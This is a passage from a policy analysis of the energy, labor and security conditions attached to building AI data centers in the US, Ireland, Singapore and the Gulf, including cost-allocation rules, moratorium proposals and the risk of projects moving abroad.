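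The January order produced little before its repeal. In April 2025 the Energy Department named 16 possible sites, more than a month after the deadline. The day after the July order, it chose four of them, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and invited proposals that autumn. The new administration did much of this work while the old order was still in force, so we cannot credit all of it to either order.

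Neither case shows that clean power or labor terms stopped a data center, because the January order never reached the stage of signing leases. The order does show a different risk of combining goals. The Trump administration objected to the clean energy terms, and when it revoked the order, it removed the security terms too. A separate order on security might have survived. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day as the revocation, called for high-security data centers for military and intelligence work, but the plan does not bind private developers.

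Offering federal land also gave the government little leverage. Developers were already building large sites on private land, where the January terms did not apply, so a company that disliked the terms could give up its federal lease and lose very little.

### Energy terms that can stop a project

Control over grid connections gives officials more leverage, because few large data centers can operate without one. Ireland has used this leverage since 2021, when its energy regulator told grid companies to judge applications by the data center's location, the generation or storage it could provide, and its ability to cut demand when power was short. Around Dublin, the grid operator effectively stopped accepting new data centers. A December 2025 policy made connections possible again, but large new sites must provide generation or storage to match their demand and, within six years, get 80 percent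 of their electricity from additional Irish renewable sources.

Ireland's 2021 policy limited new connections without reducing demand. Data centers used 14 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2021 and 22 percent in 2024, because companies kept expanding under earlier contracts. Some developers also turned to gas to generate their own power, which worked against Ireland's climate goals.

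Singapore rationed data center capacity. It paused new data centers in 2019, then in 2022 invited companies to compete for about 60 megawatts. Applicants needed a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or lower, meaning cooling and other overhead could add at most 30 percent to the electricity used by the computers. In July 2023, Singapore awarded about 80 megawatts to four of more than 20 applicants. In a second round, opened in December 2025, it offered at least 200 megawatts and tightened the limit to 1.25.

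The winners were Equinix, Microsoft, the Chinese data center company GDS, and a partnership that included ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. That choice matters for chip security, but efficiency tests do not cover who will use the computing power. Singapore had no reason to apply American policy, but a government that cares about remote access would need a separate test for it.

### Who pays for power in the United States

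American officials have mostly tried to make data centers pay for electricity instead of limiting how much they can use. In 2025, Ohio regulators let the utility AEP require new data centers above 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. Connection requests then fell from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13. Many of the dropped requests were probably speculative, since developers often apply in several places for one data center. Virginia regulators approved similar minimum payments and 14-year contracts for Dominion Energy customers using 25 megawatts or more, starting in January 2027.

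The federal government at first relied on a promise from large technology companies, which signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March 2026 and agreed to cover the costs of powering their data centers. TechRadar noted that the pledge was voluntary and gave little detail on what the signers would pay for. In July, President Trump planned to announce that 23 governors had also signed, according to Rowe's *Trump speaks about Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers' Growing Energy Demands* reports that a House bill to put the pledge into law would require state regulators only to consider a full-cost standard for sites of 100 megawatts or more.

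The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, also moved cautiously. In June it told regional grid operators to fix their rules on large customers, but *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that this stopped short of what the administration wanted. One commissioner warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

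PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., then proposed a rule close to Ireland's. During shortages, it would cut power to large customers that had not brought new generation to match their demand. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that the commission rejected most of the proposal in October because it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. A condition that one national regulator can impose in Ireland may therefore need new legislation in the United States.

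Later that month Trump said that large new data centers were "mandated by me to make their own electricity," according to Political Wire's *Trump Says Data Centers Must Provide Own Electricity* (2026). Congress instead made data centers pay for the electric service and infrastructure built for them, through the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on December 3, 2026. EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Law Requiring Bitcoin Miners and AI Sites to Bear Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) reports that utilities may not recover the added costs of generation, storage, transmission and distribution from other customers. It also reports that a site may pay less for transmission if it accepts non-firm service, which the grid operator can interrupt. This resembles the PJM plan, except that the data center chooses whether to take the risk.

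| Measure | Sites covered | Requirement | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio's terms | Above 25 MW | Payment for at least 85 percent of reserved power | Requests fell by more than half |
| Virginia's new customer class | 25 MW or more | Long contracts with minimum payments | Starts in January 2027 |
| House ratepayer bill | 100 MW or more | States must consider a full-cost standard | Congress passed a broader law |
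| Affordability and Jobs Act | Qualifying sites on the bulk power system | Full cost of service and infrastructure | FERC has still to write its rules |

FERC has until early March 2027 to propose the transmission rules and another year to finish them. In *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, McCarthy (2026) says the main question is how the commission will prioritize its new work. Until it decides, nobody can say how much a data center will pay.

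The law also speeds up permits for power plants and transmission lines, so builders gain something in return. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, describes it as a major boost to the AI boom. The law's cost rules apply equally to a site that trains models for the Pentagon and one that rents chips to a shell company, so they neither weaken nor support the security terms.

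### Labor agreements on construction sites

Project labor agreements usually set wages, let union halls supply workers and forbid strikes. A builder gives up some choice of contractors in return for a steadier labor supply, which may be a good trade where electricians are scarce. TSMC's experience in Arizona shows the risk of leaving labor terms unsettled. In 2023 it wanted to bring in specialists from Taiwan, and local unions objected. The two sides agreed on training, safety and foreign workers that December, after TSMC had already announced a delay to the project.

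Good evidence on cost comes from housing construction. Jason Ward, an economist at the research institute RAND, studied a Los Angeles program that required a project labor agreement for publicly funded housing projects of 65 units or more. He estimated that the requirement raised construction costs by 14.5 percent, and found that many developers proposed projects just below the threshold. A data center rule that starts at 100 megawatts could similarly encourage developers to build sites just under that size.

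Labor costs matter less for a data center because chips account for most of the cost. If chips make up 60 percent of the cost and everything else becomes 14.5 percent more expensive, the whole site costs about 6 percent more. That is probably an overestimate, since "everything else" includes equipment such as transformers, whose prices do not depend on who installs them.

Some proposals would extend labor terms to the grid. According to Congress.wiki's summary, a bill that Representative Paul Tonko introduced in April 2026 combines labor and clean-energy priorities with separate grid queues for data centers and payment for local upgrades. If those priorities decided which data centers connected first, meeting them would be very valuable to builders. A utility could also support security this way, by connecting a data center sooner if its operator had passed an audit of its customer checks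 and its protection of model weights.

### Proposals to stop building

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez go much further. Their AI Data Center Moratorium Act would halt new AI data centers until the country had laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains with workers, and protect communities from higher power bills and environmental harm. It would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar laws. That would be a very broad form of linkage, because a country's access to American chips would depend on its labor, energy and safety policies.

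The halt could last a long time, since it would end only when lawmakers had met the hardest demand. If Congress agreed on electricity costs within a year but argued about AI safety for five, builders would wait five years. A halt on construction would not make existing data centers safer, and companies could still train more capable models on the chips they already have, though supporters who care most about safety may still see a long delay as an advantage.

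Combs and Cabral (2026) report in *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* that the idea of a national moratorium gained support after the midterm elections, in which Republicans lost both chambers of Congress. In November, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a halt (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Food & Water Watch's campaign page *Congress* lists Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, as a supporter of a moratorium. A national halt is still unlikely while Trump can veto it, but Democrats could demand stricter conditions in exchange for other legislation.

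As of early December 2026, the federal position was to build data centers quickly at home and make them pay for their power. Trump urged communities to accept data centers and bargain for money, saying in November, "Make them pay you" (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*).

### Do the conditions win local consent?

Supporters of energy and labor terms argue that without them, local opposition will stop construction altogether. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local campaigns, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of that value was in delayed projects, and some of the projects might have failed anyway. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, published by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, cites a Gallup poll in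 which 70 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area.

Whether the conditions reduce this opposition is less clear. AGSI also cites Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys in which local opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in the four months before the summer of 2026. Companies signed the ratepayer pledge early in that period. The pledge may have failed because it was voluntary, or because few people had heard of it. The stricter December law will be a better test, but the first reactions were not encouraging. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law*, reports concern about growth and utility costs from Senator Tim Kaine and in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers.

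A Michigan project shows that a developer can offer generous terms and still lack local consent. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township refused to rezone farmland for a data center of more than a gigawatt that would serve OpenAI and Oracle. The developer, which had promised thousands of union construction jobs, sued. The township feared it would lose and settled within weeks, with the developer agreeing to pay about $14 million for farmland preservation, fire services and other local needs. The project went ahead, but many residents still opposed it.

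The terms also benefit different people. A labor agreement can win over construction unions, while neighbors may care more about noise, water or their power bills. A rule on power costs helps customers across a region but doesn't address a data center's other effects on people who live nearby.

The conditions seem to have been more useful in Congress. The Senate passed the Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33, with 14 Democrats in favor, according to *Senate Passes Permitting Bill 62 to 33, Heads to the House* (Henderson, 2026). Without those Democrats, the bill would have had 48 votes, short of the 60 it needed to overcome a filibuster. The cost rules were only one attraction, since the act also makes it easier to build transmission lines, wind farms and solar farms. Still, the vote is better evidence that added goals can build a legislative majority than that they can persuade a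 town's residents.

### Do they push compute abroad?

The opposite worry is that conditions at home will send data centers to countries with weaker safeguards. The cost of power alone seems too small to do this. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $33 billion, assuming it holds 500,000 chips at $40,000 each and chips make up 60 percent of the total cost. If new power plants and lines cost $3 billion, paying for all of them would add about 9 percent. But if the site would earn 10 percent a year on its cost, a one-year delay would lose $3.3 billion. A builder should therefore prefer paying for its power supply to waiting a year, and a rule that speeds up construction may keep compute at home even if it raises the price.

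Limits on quantity are more likely to move projects. During and after Singapore's pause, data centers spread across the border in Johor, Malaysia. The research firm DC Byte put Johor's capacity at about 10 megawatts in 2021 and more than 1,300 in 2024, including planned sites. Cheap land and power would have attracted some of these projects anyway. BIS later listed both Malaysia and Singapore as diversion risks, so the move may not have taken the chips anywhere less safe in the US government's view, though it did create many more sites to inspect.

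For American companies, the most likely alternative to building at home is the Gulf. AGSI reports that Silicon Valley is exploring sites abroad as domestic opposition grows, and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE are competing for them. The risk of moving there depends on the security terms. Since July 2026, approved companies in the UAE have been able to receive advanced chips without a license, so a data center that moves from Virginia to Abu Dhabi does not automatically face strict terms. A halt to building at home would also weaken Washington's bargaining position, because if American developers depended on Gulf data centers for their next models, suspending a Gulf operator over a breach would interrupt their work too.

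On November 20, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries. He gave no details and said he had not yet told his own officials, according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026). He also said the administration would not allow a project in Finland, where few people would expect chips to be diverted to China. According to MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026), the threat adds risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the Gulf.

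The tax could keep some construction in the United States, but it would conflict with other American policies. The government encouraged American companies to help run the Abu Dhabi campus, and the November export rule favors US-headquartered operators in countries with a diversion risk. A tax on those companies would leave foreign operators free to build the same data centers with the same chips. More of the computing power abroad would then belong to owners that American regulators find harder to reach.
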